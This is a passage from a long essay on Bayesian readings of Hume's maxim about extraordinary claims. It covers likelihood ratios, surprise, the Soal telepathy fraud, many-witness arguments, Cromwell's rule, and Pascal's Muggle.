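The revised maxim also explains why adding detail usually doesn't make a report less credible. Adding the jockey's name to the news about Foinavon makes the event less probable, but a mistaken report containing that name is also less probable. A detail makes a report less credible only if a mistaken or invented report would be likely to include it. Millican therefore expects the revision to shift attention from the abstract argument in the first part of Hume's essay to the second part, which is about the psychology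 that produces false reports.

### Strong evidence is common

Price's lottery does not refute the Bayesian reading of the maxim. The prior odds against ticket 79 were long and did require a large likelihood ratio, but an ordinary announcement supplied one.

Mark Xu generalises the point in *strong evidence is common*, the forum post that discussed stock traders. Before Xu introduces himself to a stranger, the odds to the stranger that his name is "Mark Xu" are, generously, 1 to a million. Afterwards, the stranger would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that Xu's driving licence shows the same name. If those odds are reasonable, the two spoken words had a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits. By the same reasoning, a Wikipedia page naming a country's capital and a computer algebra program's answer to a sum are both very strong evidence.

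The ratio is easier to understand if we treat a name like a lottery ticket. Suppose one person in 21 gives a false name, and false names are spread evenly over a million possibilities. The probability of hearing "Mark Xu" is then 20/21 if that is the person's name and about 1/21 of a millionth if it is not, so the ratio is 20 million.

Some commenters on the post felt there was a trick in it. One of them, Duncan Sabien, objected to the precision of the 24 bits. Xu gets that figure by working backwards from the stranger's final confidence, so it is only as reliable as that confidence. Another, Marcello Herreshoff, suggested that such large ratios mostly make an improbable hypothesis a serious candidate, and seldom make a serious candidate nearly certain. If one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfect forgery, inspecting driving licences could never make anyone more than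 99.9% sure of a name.

How much a statement proves also depends on how likely people are to make it when it is false. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, describes someone who is asked whether they are evil and answers "no". The parody puts the likelihood ratio of that answer below 2, since evil people would also say no.

A commenter on Xu's post said they would have been suspicious if Xu had claimed to be called "Lee Kuan Yew", the name of Singapore's first prime minister. The prior probability of meeting someone with that name need not be much lower than for "Mark Xu", but people who are joking or inventing a name are much more likely to choose a famous one. The commenter borrows the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between claims that are merely unlikely and claims that are "fishy".

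### Surprise and the rigged draw

Some outcomes seem suspicious even to people who see them for themselves. Every sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has the same probability, about 1 in 10³⁰, yet 100 heads would make almost anyone suspect the coin, while a jumble of heads and tails would not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives another example in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). If someone wins a lottery with a billion tickets, people aren't suspicious, because somebody had to win. If the same person wins three lotteries with a thousand tickets each, people suspect fraud, although the probability is again one in a billion.

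Paul Horwich's *Probability and Evidence* (2016), first published in 1982, gives the best-known account of the difference. Horwich starts by observing that surprise is more than the failure of an expectation, since the explosion of the moon would surprise people who had never thought about it. He proposes that an improbable outcome is surprising if it casts serious doubt on the assumptions that made it seem improbable. This happens when a rival view of the circumstances would make the outcome highly probable and was not too implausible to begin with. For the three lotteries, the rival view is that someone rigged the draws.

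Suppose, for illustration, that the same thousand people enter all three small lotteries, and that one organiser in 100,000 cheats so that a friend among the entrants wins every time. If the draws are honest, the probability that Anna wins all three is one in a billion. If the organiser cheats, it is one in a thousand, because the friend could be any of the entrants. Anna's three wins therefore have a likelihood ratio of a million in favour of cheating, and the odds of cheating rise from about 1 to 100,000 to about 10 to 1. In the single lottery with a billion tickets, Anna's chance is one in a billion whether the draw is honest or the organiser cheats for a friend who could be any of a billion entrants. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her win is no evidence of cheating.

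As with the witness's mistakes, how much an outcome supports a rival explanation depends on how widely that explanation spreads its probability across possible outcomes. The rival doesn't have to make the outcome likely. Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, gives figures in which an outcome has a probability of only 0.5% if the original assumptions are false, but this is nine times its probability if they are true. The outcome therefore lowers the probability of those assumptions from 90% to 50%.

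George Schlesinger objected that an outcome can be surprising even when no rival explanation is available. In his example, a tornado touches down in three places and destroys one house in each. All three houses belong to the same man, and he owns no others. The story seems to be so surprising partly because nobody can think of a neat explanation. Harker (2012), in *A Surprise for Horwich*, also argues that Horwich's definition misses important features of surprise.

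Baras replies that these critics are describing a feeling, which people can have without any reason to doubt that something was chance. Lottery winners are astonished, but they have no reason to think that anyone rigged the draw. Conversely, if a coin has already landed heads a thousand times, another head surprises nobody, yet the run still needs an explanation. The reply works for the maxim, which concerns what people should believe. It also suggests how to treat Schlesinger's tornado. Someone who checks the wreckage and the title deeds should accept the coincidence, but someone who hears the story at a party has a good rival explanation for why it is being told, which is that people embellish their anecdotes.

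Baras also objects to Horwich's account. Suppose that ten rolls of a die come out 3535353535. This seems to call for an explanation as much as ten fives would, but a weighted die would not produce it. A magician who likes that sequence might have controlled the die, but a different magician might like 1642346124, so every sequence would have a rival hypothesis that explains it perfectly. Horwich's account therefore needs a rule about which rival hypotheses count.

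Horwich's own rule is that the rival must have a non-negligible prior. Baras accepts that a version of this rule can give the right verdicts, but objects that ordinary Bayesian reasoning then produces them without any appeal to surprise. This is a serious objection to philosophers who want "this calls for an explanation" to be an independent reason for belief, but it helps anyone using the maxim, because they can do without a theory of surprise. Bostrom similarly recommends dropping the talk of surprise from arguments that the universe is surprisingly well suited to life, and instead working out how probable each hypothesis is given the evidence.

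The possibility that a magician controls the die then poses little difficulty. A fair die produces any given sequence of ten rolls about once in 60 million attempts. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is controlling the die, and that people who control dice choose equally among a thousand simple patterns, including 3535353535. The likelihood ratio for that sequence is about 60,000, which raises the odds that someone controlled the die to about 6 to 1. Hardly anyone controlling a die would choose 1642346124, so that sequence leaves the odds roughly unchanged or lowers them. We can always imagine a magician who favors exactly that sequence, but we must then divide the small prior probability of such magicians among all 60 million sequences they might favor.

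### When does a low probability count?

In everyday use, a claim is extraordinary if an ordinary report is not enough to establish it. Millican's comparison identifies such claims, but it requires two probabilities that people seldom know. Two simpler checks usually give the same answer.

One can test whether a claim is extraordinary by replacing its details with others of the same kind. If some claim of that kind was bound to be true, the original is improbable only because it is specific. Some lottery ticket had to win, and Xu had to be called something. But "A man in this town rose into the air on Tuesday" stays about as improbable if the town or the day is changed.

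The other check is whether people who were mistaken, lying or joking would be especially likely to make this particular claim. Ticket 80 was just as likely to win as ticket 79, but the witness had bet on 79, so a false report from her would more likely name 79. A claim that fails either check needs better evidence than an ordinary report. When people have seen the outcome themselves, such as a run of heads, the second check is whether a cheat or a faulty coin would be especially likely to produce it.

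Under the first check, we can excuse a claim's detail only if someone was in a position to learn the details. No one has witnessed the events in a forecast, so each detail added to a scenario for, say, the development of advanced AI makes that scenario less probable.

The checks must also cover everything the listener is asked to believe. Laplace imagined one witness who saw a man dead fifteen days ago and another who saw him alive yesterday. Neither report is remarkable alone, but together they imply a resurrection. He modelled this with two urns, one holding a million white balls and the other a million black ones. Someone draws a ball from one urn, puts it into the other, and then draws a ball from that second urn. One witness sees the first draw and another sees the second. Each witness is right nine times in ten, and both say "white". Each report alone is 90% likely to be true. But both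 can be true only if the single white ball moved into the black urn came straight out again, and given the two reports, the probability of that is about 1 in 222,000.

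## How far can reports and witnesses raise a very low probability?

In Laplace's urn example, a report of a white ball had a likelihood ratio of only 9, however rare white balls were. Every report has a limit of this kind. This includes scientific papers as well as eyewitness testimony, because most people know an experiment only through someone's account of it.

An *error hypothesis* is any explanation of a report by mistake, selection or fraud instead of by the truth of the claim. Suppose the claim is false, and let e be the probability that mistake, selection or fraud would produce this same report anyway. The top of the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1, and the bottom cannot be less than e. Therefore

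**likelihood ratio of a report ≤ 1 / e**

If the chance of getting a report when the claim is false is one in a thousand, the report can multiply the claim's odds by at most a thousand. A claim with a prior probability of one in a billion would then rise to about one in a million at most. A more impressive report raises this limit only if error or fraud would be less likely to produce it.

### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

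The physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003) works through a published telepathy experiment in a section of *Probability Theory* called *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*. In the 1940s, the London mathematician Samuel Soal asked Gloria Stewart to guess which of five cards another person had as a target. With a one in five chance of guessing correctly by luck, the expected number of correct guesses in 37,100 trials was 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and his colleague Frederick Bateman reported 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations higher.

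Her success rate was 25.36%. To compare luck with a telepathic ability of exactly that strength, we multiply together the ratios for her 9,410 hits and 27,690 misses:

(0.2536 / 0.2)^9,410 × (0.7464 / 0.8)^27,690 ≈ 10¹³⁶

Jaynes warns that the bell curve is unreliable so far from the average. It would have overstated this ratio by a factor of more than a hundred million. The comparison also favors telepathy a little, because it uses the strength of telepathic ability that best fits the data. Averaging over every possible success rate instead would reduce the ratio by a factor of less than 200.

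Jaynes gave telepathy a prior of about one in ten billion, or −100 decibels. If luck and telepathy were the only possibilities, the data would give odds of about 10¹²⁶ to 1 in favor of telepathy. He remained unconvinced because there are other possibilities. The experimenters might have made mistakes in their records or left out Mrs Stewart's bad days. She might have used a small mirror that nobody noticed, or someone might have invented the results. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", intentional or not, and thinks a reader could list about a hundred that are not too far-fetched.

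Suppose the error hypotheses have a combined prior probability of one in a thousand and would make the reported score as likely as telepathy would. Jaynes makes the second assumption, but the one-in-a-thousand figure is only illustrative.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the report, relative to telepathy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | about 99.9% | 10⁻¹³⁶ | about 10⁻¹³³ |
| Telepathy | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
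| Error or fraud | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | almost 100% |

The data have ruled out luck, but they cannot distinguish telepathy from error, so the relative odds of those two have not changed. Telepathy is now a thousand times more probable than it was, which is the largest increase possible here.

A cheat could have aimed at any score, so the error hypotheses should spread their probability over many possible results, as the witness's mistakes did in the lottery. Telepathy doesn't predict a success rate of 25% either, and this spreading hardly changes the comparison unless telepathy predicts the score much better than cheating does.

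### Why a more sensational result can make matters worse

At Mrs Stewart's rate of success, the likelihood ratio against luck reaches 1,000 after about 800 guesses. Luck and error are then equally probable, and the probability of telepathy is about 1 in 20 million. The other 36,000 guesses raise the probability of telepathy only to 1 in 10 million, while the probability of error rises from about 50% to near certainty. Better data therefore mostly strengthen belief in error for a reader who starts by thinking error more probable than telepathy. Jaynes found the same observation in Laplace, who wrote that people who recite miracles reduce the belief they want to inspire.

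So researchers can persuade such a reader only by making error less probable than the effect. Jaynes had to do this for his own work. In the 1980s, he and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method of estimating the frequencies in a signal that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought people would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but they found it more probable that the two were charlatans than that a method could be that good. He and Bretthorst gave away their programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data, and it gained acceptance.

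Independent replication also answers the complaint that Jaynes's reasoning would let people dismiss anything. He said that no experiment of the kind done with Mrs Stewart could convince him about her, but an experiment that sceptics can repeat for themselves is different, because a mistake or fraud by the original researchers would not carry over to the repetition.

### What investigators found in Soal's records

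Soal seemed an unlikely fraud. *S.G. Soal* (Scott, 1988) recounts that Soal had collected more than 120,000 guesses without finding anything, and that he openly scorned the American researchers who reported successes. His best-known experiments, with Basil Shackleton, took place in front of witnesses. After each session, the experimenters copied the score sheets by hand and posted the copies to C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher known for extreme caution. Broad was convinced, and for years parapsychologists cited the series as a model.

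Soal admitted in 1956 that he had lost the original records, and in 1960 that a participant, Mrs Albert, had reported seeing him change ones into fours and fives. In 1973, Scott and a colleague found statistical traces of such changes in three of the 40 sittings, including the one at which she had made her accusation. In 1978, Betty Markwick showed that Soal had reused long runs of target digits with extra digits inserted, and that the extra digits were nearly always hits. Most parapsychologists then stopped defending him. *Soal's Target Digits* (2010) notes that Markwick later described the evidence of fraud as "virtually conclusive" for some runs in only two sittings, and as "suggestive only" for runs in another six.

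The records of Mrs Stewart's guesses took longer to examine. Markwick and Donald West published their investigation in 2018, according to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*. They found that most of the score sheets and nearly all the guess sheets in the archive were copies that Soal had made later, some with crude imitations of witnesses' signatures. When Bateman was shown one of these copies, he said his signature was a forgery. On the surviving original score sheets, some target digits that produced hits differed from the rest in ink or alignment. Markwick suggests that Soal swapped in false guess sheets during the sessions and altered target digits to match. The encyclopedia, which the Society for Psychical Research publishes, concludes that nobody can trust any of his experiments with her.

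Jaynes's argument did not depend on this discovery. A reader in 1954 could judge cheating more probable than telepathy without knowing how Soal might have cheated. But the case shows how people can underestimate e, because Soal's reputation and elaborate precautions had persuaded able people that fraud was hardly worth considering.

Parapsychologists have replied that fraud also occurs in other sciences without discrediting them. Scott answers that nobody doubts that the subject matter of those sciences exists, whereas the existence of telepathy is in dispute. A chemist usually reports something with a much higher prior probability, so a likelihood ratio of a few hundred is often enough to make the report credible.

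### How many witnesses would it take?

Even if one report can raise a probability only so far, many reports together may have no such limit. Hume rejected this for at least one case. He imagined Queen Elizabeth's physicians, the court and Parliament all testifying that she had died and come back to life a month later, and wrote that he would still not believe them.

Charles Babbage replied in 1838 that enough witnesses can establish any miracle. If they are independent and each tells the truth more often than not, he argued, there is always some number of them whose agreement in a falsehood would be more improbable than the miracle. Earman gives the claim an exact form. Let m be the prior probability of the event, p the probability that a witness reports it if it happened, and q the probability that a witness reports it if it did not. After N independent witnesses have all reported the event,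 its probability is

1 / (1 + [(1 − m) / m] × (q / p)^N)

In odds form, this is simply

**posterior odds = prior odds × (p / q)^N**

When witnesses have p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, each report multiplies the odds of the event by 9. If the event's prior probability is one in a billion, nine reports raise it to 28%, ten to 78%, and twelve to above 99%.

Earman points out that the witnesses can be much worse than Babbage required. The formula works whenever p is greater than q, even if each witness would probably report the event when it had not happened. Witnesses with p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 are very unreliable, but 52 of them would be enough for the one-in-a-billion event. If p equals q, the number of witnesses makes no difference, and if q is greater, each additional report makes the event less probable.

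As with Fred's repeated tests, the multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. A shared illusion or agreed lie breaks this condition. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that something would make all the witnesses report the event falsely. The probability of their agreeing on a falsehood is then at least one in 10,000, however many there are, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10,000. The ten witnesses who had raised the event's probability to 78% now raise it only to about 1 in 287,000. For them to raise it past 50%, the chance of a shared error would have to be below about one in four billion.

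### Reports of alien abduction

Earman's formula creates a problem for Earman himself. Many Americans say that aliens have abducted them, and he doesn't believe it. He sees only five ways to resist so much testimony.

Earman could avoid the conclusion that enough independent witnesses should make him believe in alien abduction by rejecting Bayesian reasoning or his analysis of multiple witnesses, but he accepts both. He could also give alien abduction a prior of zero, but he considers this rash, since many stars have planets and life on some of them might have learned to travel. Enough independent reports would overcome a prior just above zero, because their combined effect grows so quickly. If each report multiplied the odds by only 1.1, a million reports would multiply them by more than 10⁴¹⁰⁰⁰. Yet Earman says that even hundreds of millions of witnesses would not make him a believer.

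Earman doubts both remaining assumptions, which concern the witnesses. He doubts that they are independent, because people who have seen the same television programmes will draw similar aliens and describe similar medical examinations. He also doubts that they are even minimally reliable, meaning that p is greater than q, and compares them to people at a faith-healing meeting, who have to suspend their critical faculties to take part. He admits that this is a personal opinion, and that supporting it would take difficult research into collective hysteria, not solemn talk of extraordinary claims requiring extraordinary proofs.

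The calculation slightly overstates the strength of the abductees' testimony, since most of them describe different abductions. Earman shows that testimony to different events can also add up, but only under stricter conditions.

He thinks that we could in principle arrange for witnesses to be independent. Millican replies that we must also know that they are. If believers in a religion all report a miracle that favors it, our experience of human nature makes collusion or a shared delusion more probable than the miracle. In the calculation above, our own probability of a shared error has to fall below one in four billion, and the witnesses' independence doesn't lower it until we learn of it. Ahmed (2015), in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, goes further and argues that even witnesses who have not colluded lack the kind of independence that would threaten Hume's argument.

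This is why physical evidence can raise the probability more than another thousand statements. Earman says that pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. Unlike the similar stories people tell, an unknown alloy cannot be explained by the influence of television.

### When agreement becomes suspicious

Additional witnesses can even lower a probability. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a model of police line-ups. In the model, half of all suspects are guilty. A witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, figures based on experiments with staged crimes. But one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out from the others, and then each witness has a 90% chance of choosing the suspect, guilty or innocent.

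The table gives the probability of guilt when every witness chooses the suspect.

| Witnesses | If no line-up is biased | If 1% are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 59% |
| 13 | above 99.99% | 52% |

In a fair line-up, ten witnesses will all identify a guilty suspect only about once in 700 cases, because each witness fails to do so nearly half the time. In a biased line-up, all ten will choose the suspect about one time in three. Ten unanimous identifications are therefore a sign of bias, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. With biased line-ups this common, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

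Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that had 23 judges for most capital cases, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges found guilty. The Talmud's stated reason is that the court must put off sentence until the next day in the hope of finding points for the defence. The model may also provide a statistical reason, although Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that judges who discuss a case are hardly independent.

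The drop depends on how often honest witnesses make mistakes. If each of them recognised a guilty suspect 99% of the time, we would expect thirteen identifications in a row when the suspect was guilty, so they wouldn't be suspicious. Unanimity counts against a claim only when honest observers would usually agree less. In other cases, a shared source of error still limits what the witnesses can prove, but more agreement doesn't weaken their evidence.

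The limit affects even mathematical calculations. Cryptographers test whether a large number is prime with a procedure that wrongly passes a composite number at most one time in four. If they run it 64 times, the probability of a wrong answer should be below 4⁻⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. But Gunn and colleagues estimate a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that, over a month, a memory error will alter the program so that it passes every number. After about 21 runs, this fault becomes the main source of error, and further runs barely make the result more reliable. Error-correcting memory nearly eliminates the fault, so it improves reliability far more than extra runs without it.

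### How often do people make such claims falsely?

All these limits depend on how common false reports are, and Palonen (2016) argues in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* that sceptics overestimate this. We know of most ordinary events only through testimony too. If thousands of people have reported black balls and nobody has reported a white one, white balls must be rare, but so must false reports of white. In Palonen's model, the two probabilities fall together as the ordinary reports accumulate, so when someone does report a white ball, the probability that the report is true is close to 50%.

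Like Millican's formula for Hume's maxim, the model assumes that mistakes are equally common in both directions, which is doubtful for miracles. It also starts without any known false reports of the uncommon event. Palonen finds that three such reports reduce the probability to about 20%, and considers this a small change. But when ordinary reports are very numerous, the formula gives roughly 1 / (k + 2) for k known false reports. A thousand exposed errors and frauds would therefore reduce the probability to about one in a thousand, so the model supports Hume on the kinds of claims that have often been exposed as false.

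The economist Robin Hanson has argued that sceptics undervalue testimony. He says that sincere people seldom make an extraordinary claim without good reason, so the claim itself is strong evidence. In *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, Hanson writes that the maxim is appropriate where people too easily make claims more extreme than their evidence can justify. His co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it appropriate for any claim with a very low prior probability.

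Hanson's example is disasters, which are rarer the more severe they are. Suppose a disaster ten times as severe is ten times as rare. If false reports of it are also ten times as rare, we should believe news of the larger disaster as readily as news of the smaller one. If false reports are only half as common, each tenfold increase in severity divides the odds that the news is true by five. As with the lottery, we can't decide whether to doubt a report from the prior alone. But a report of a rarer event is equally credible only if false reports become rarer as fast as the events do, and for telepathy or resurrection they plainly haven't. Yudkowsky's rule is therefore a good guide to such claims, while Hanson's explains why we believe a news agency that reports a catastrophe.

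### Stones from the sky

Sceptical reasoning of this kind has sometimes led people to reject the truth. Jaynes recalls that when Laplace was young, educated people did not believe in meteorites. Stones fell from the sky so rarely that hardly any scholar had seen it happen, and the idea seemed preposterous to those who knew the laws of mechanics. They dismissed the reports as the folklore of ignorant people, while people who knew no mechanics correctly accepted that stones could fall from the sky.

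In 1803, stones fell at L'Aigle in Normandy, and Jean-Baptiste Biot and other French scientists studied the fragments. Educated people, including Laplace, changed their minds.

Jaynes takes the story as a reminder that listeners who reason consistently can still disbelieve people who are telling the truth. The scholars reasoned much as he did about Mrs Stewart. They thought stones from the sky less probable than a popular taste for marvels, so more tales of the same kind could not persuade them. Their mistake was in their estimates. The laws of mechanics are consistent with a stone falling from the sky, and the scholars' inability to think where it might come from was too little reason to set the prior so low. They also had too little reason to assume that a love of marvels explained all the reports. But their prior was above zero, so the fragments could still change their minds.

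## What if a prior is so low that no evidence can move it?

The French scholars could change their minds about meteorites because their prior for stones falling from the sky was low but not zero. A prior of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by, so no evidence can raise it. Evidence can't lower a prior of 1 either, because the claim's denial then has a prior of zero.

Lindley called the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the Church of Scotland in August 1650 and begged its leaders to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Statistics How To's *Cromwell's rule* quotes Lindley's best-known statement of the rule, "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". He says one in a million is enough, but a person who allows no probability will be unmoved by an army of astronauts returning with samples.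 Suppose the samples would be a billion times more probable if the moon were cheese than if it weren't. Someone who started at one in a million would then put the odds that the moon was cheese at about 1,000 to 1, but a probability that started at zero would stay there.

Lindley made an exception for matters of logic. In *Staying Regular?*, the philosopher Alan Hájek suggests that the exception is slightly too narrow. "Clinton is the number 17" breaks no rule of logic, but nobody needs evidence to reject it.

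Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that probabilities of 0 and 1 lie infinitely far from even odds on the logarithmic scale, so nobody who started anywhere else could have reached them with a finite amount of evidence. Another argument against assigning zero comes from betting. A person who gives a claim zero credence should think it fair to give away a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, although they might lose by this and cannot gain. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, replies that people need not treat a bet as fair just because its expected value is zero, and can decline this one because it offers only a possible loss.

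### When infinitely many things could happen

*Regularity* is the principle that every open possibility deserves a credence above zero, and many philosophers now think that nobody can always obey it. Easwaran gives the example of a dart thrown at random at a board. The dart's centre could land exactly on the vertical line that divides the board in half. If a strip around that line is 1/n as wide as the board, the dart has a 1/n chance of landing in it. The line lies inside every such strip, however narrow, so the probability of hitting the line itself is below 1/n for every n. No ordinary positive number is that small, so the probability must be zero. The same argument gives every other vertical line a probability of zero, even though the dart must land on one of them.

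Earman explains in *Believing the Unbelievable* that some priors must be zero whenever there are too many mutually exclusive possibilities to put in a list, even an infinite one. At most ten of them can each have a probability of at least a tenth, at most a hundred can each have at least a hundredth, and so on, so all the possibilities with a positive probability can be listed. The points on a line, for example, cannot all be listed, so some of them must have a probability of zero.

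David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed giving such possibilities *infinitesimal* credences, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson objected with the example of a fair coin tossed forever. Every toss lands heads only if the first does and all the rest do, so the probability of endless heads from the first toss is half the probability of endless heads from the second. But a run that starts at the second toss is the same kind of event, only a little later, so the two probabilities should be equal. Zero is the only number equal to half of itself, even among infinitesimals, so both probabilities would be zero. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, thinks the argument is mistaken. In his corrected version, shifting the sequence along by one toss changes its probability. That would save regularity, but only by giving up the very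 natural assumption that the shift makes no difference.

Hájek describes the dispute as an arms race. Defenders of regularity can add more numbers to use as probabilities, and opponents can then add more possibilities. The mathematician and philosopher Alexander Pruss proved that the opponents can always succeed, because some possibility must get probability zero whenever there are more possibilities than numbers. Hájek concludes that regularity is untenable.

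Infinitesimal priors would do little to help the maxim anyway. Easwaran shows that if a claim has an infinitesimal prior, evidence with any ordinary positive probability leaves it infinitesimal. Only evidence whose own prior was infinitesimal or zero can make someone believe the claim. The astronauts would no more persuade someone with an infinitesimal prior for a cheese moon than someone with a prior of zero.

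None of this justifies giving telepathy a prior of zero. Each point where the dart could land has probability zero because there are infinitely many, all equally probable, whereas "some people can read minds" is one of a handful of explanations for a set of card guesses. Also, nobody can measure a landing point with infinite precision, so no one will ever have to believe that the dart hit one particular point. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, says that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners do not come up in scientific practice. Some related cases do, and he argues that ordinary probabilities can handle them.

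### Sixty-six bits

A positive prior can still be too small to be useful. A prior of 10⁻²⁰, the figure assumed earlier for Hume's miracle, is about −66 bits or −200 decibels. Raising it to even odds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10²⁰.

An ordinary report can provide that much evidence when a claim is improbable only because it is specific, as with a lottery result or the exact sequence of 67 coin tosses.

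Suppose you see a man rise into the air, an event to which you had given a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰. If the chance of your dreaming, hallucinating or misremembering such a scene on any given day is one in a hundred million, your experience has a likelihood ratio of at most 10⁸, or 27 bits, and the probability that he rose is still only about 10⁻¹². You can call your friends over, film him and check for wires, but all of that evidence also reaches you through your own senses and memory. If there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that you imagined the whole episode, including the friends and the film, then nothing you experience can raise the probability above about one in 100,000.

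The limit on what a report can prove therefore also applies to what a person sees firsthand. Suppose, for illustration, that an event like this has a prior of 10⁻²⁰. Seeing it can raise the probability to even odds only if the chance of a complete mental breakdown that would produce the same experience is also below 10⁻²⁰. It is hard to see how anyone could know that about themselves.

### Pascal's Muggle

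Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) gives an extreme case of the problem. A stranger says that our universe is a computer simulation, and that for five dollars he will use his powers over it to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If we value the offer by multiplying the lives saved by the probability that it is honest, it is worth far more than five dollars even at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Yudkowsky calls this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the chance of an infinite reward makes it worth betting on God.

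One common way to set priors is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. That doesn't help here, because even a number as large as a googolplex takes few bits to describe. Another proposal, the *leverage penalty*, divides the prior by roughly the number of people one could affect if the claim were true. Robin Hanson argued for it on the grounds that if the fate of N people depends on a few decision-makers, a randomly chosen person has only a few chances in N of being one of them. With the penalty, the expected number of lives saved falls to about one, however many the stranger offers.

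The stranger then turns his rags into robes filled with tiny galaxies and tears a burning hole in the sky, while people in the street scream. The person with the leverage penalty still doesn't believe him. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that even on extremely generous assumptions, a century of sensory experience could not supply a likelihood ratio above 10 to the power of 10²⁶. The person would always find it more probable that their neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the scene. Yudkowsky calls such a person a Muggle, the Harry Potter word for people without magic.

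A few days later, a colleague of the same person finds simple equations that exactly fit all the telescope data on dark energy. If they are right, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people, and whether those people ever live depends partly on what we do now. The Muggle concludes that the equations must be wrong. This example is more damaging than the torn sky because physicists know how to judge equations that fit the data, while few people know how they ought to react to a hole in the sky.

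One of Yudkowsky's several replies is that evidence can overcome the penalty when the number of lives at stake is less extreme. If people on Earth could affect 10⁸⁰ future lives, he puts the penalty at about 10⁻⁶⁸, which would take about 226 bits of evidence to offset. He thinks ordinary experience can supply that much, because very few beings in such a universe would have experiences like ours.

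Yudkowsky also considers paying the stranger while continuing to disbelieve him. If the torn sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion, it raises the probability of the stranger's claim from 1/N to a billion/N. With N lives at stake, paying then saves a billion lives in expectation, which is well worth five dollars. The person at least responds to the evidence in proportion to its strength. But Yudkowsky finds the reasoning suspiciously clever, since the person hands over the money while almost certain it will do no good.

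Yudkowsky's preferred reply is to reconsider the prior itself. If someone gives a claim a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰, they should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks or whether they set the prior wrongly, rather than just move to 10⁻⁹⁰. Evidence that strong turns up for a false claim at most once in ten billion times. Yudkowsky admits that this breaks the rules for a perfect Bayesian, who would have worked out the right prior at the start, but he defends it for people, who cannot foresee everything their assumptions imply.

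Another response is to accept the extreme confidence. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that being extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken is the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. Refusing a stranger who has offered no evidence is surely right, but the Muggle differs from the rest of us by still refusing after the sky has opened.

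### Finding a prior by imagining evidence

Few people can say whether their prior for telepathy is one in a million or one in a trillion. The statistician I. J. Good suggested a way to find out, which he called the *device of imaginary results*. People imagine stronger and stronger evidence for telepathy until they would be undecided, then work backwards to their prior. If evidence with a likelihood ratio of L would bring them to even odds, their prior odds must be 1 to L.

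Jaynes applies the device to telepathy in his textbook, and the forum post *I need help* goes through his steps. Suppose a man tries to read digits from 0 to 9 in another person's mind. The probability of a correct answer is one in ten if he is guessing and close to 1 if he can really do it, so each correct answer adds 10 decibels. Someone who would be undecided after ten correct answers in a row has a prior of −100 decibels, or one in ten billion, which is the figure Jaynes gave for telepathy. Someone who would need twelve to become undecided has a prior a hundred times lower. Jaynes then asks readers, as an exercise, to find their own priors for claims such as that Achilles really lived, that dinosaurs survive in remote places, or that owls can see in total darkness.

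The imagined experiment must leave no room for cheating. Otherwise people will conclude from the ten correct answers only that there was a trick, and they will mistake their suspicion of the experimenter for a low prior for telepathy. If cheating is ruled out, the thought experiment can correct people's priors in either direction. A person who casually gives telepathy a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is committed to remaining doubtful after 99 correct digits in a row, but very few people would still doubt it then. A person who says that no result could persuade them either has a prior of zero or thinks that no experiment could exclude error.

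The stranger in *Pascal's Muggle* tries to use this device to show that Yudkowsky's prior cannot be as small as he says. He argues that Yudkowsky admits he would take him seriously if he tore open the sky, and that this evidence has only a limited likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky rejects the inference. If the sky really opened, he would partly be discovering that he had reasoned badly about his prior, and imagining the scene does not show that he has. This is a fair reply to a stranger who asks for five dollars and offers only a story. But anyone could use it to protect any prior, however small, and the possibility of having reasoned badly already exists before the sky opens.

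### The chance that the argument is wrong

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out how to allow for that possibility in advance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider experts who calculate that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. The calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe only if the experts' argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability we want is

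P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

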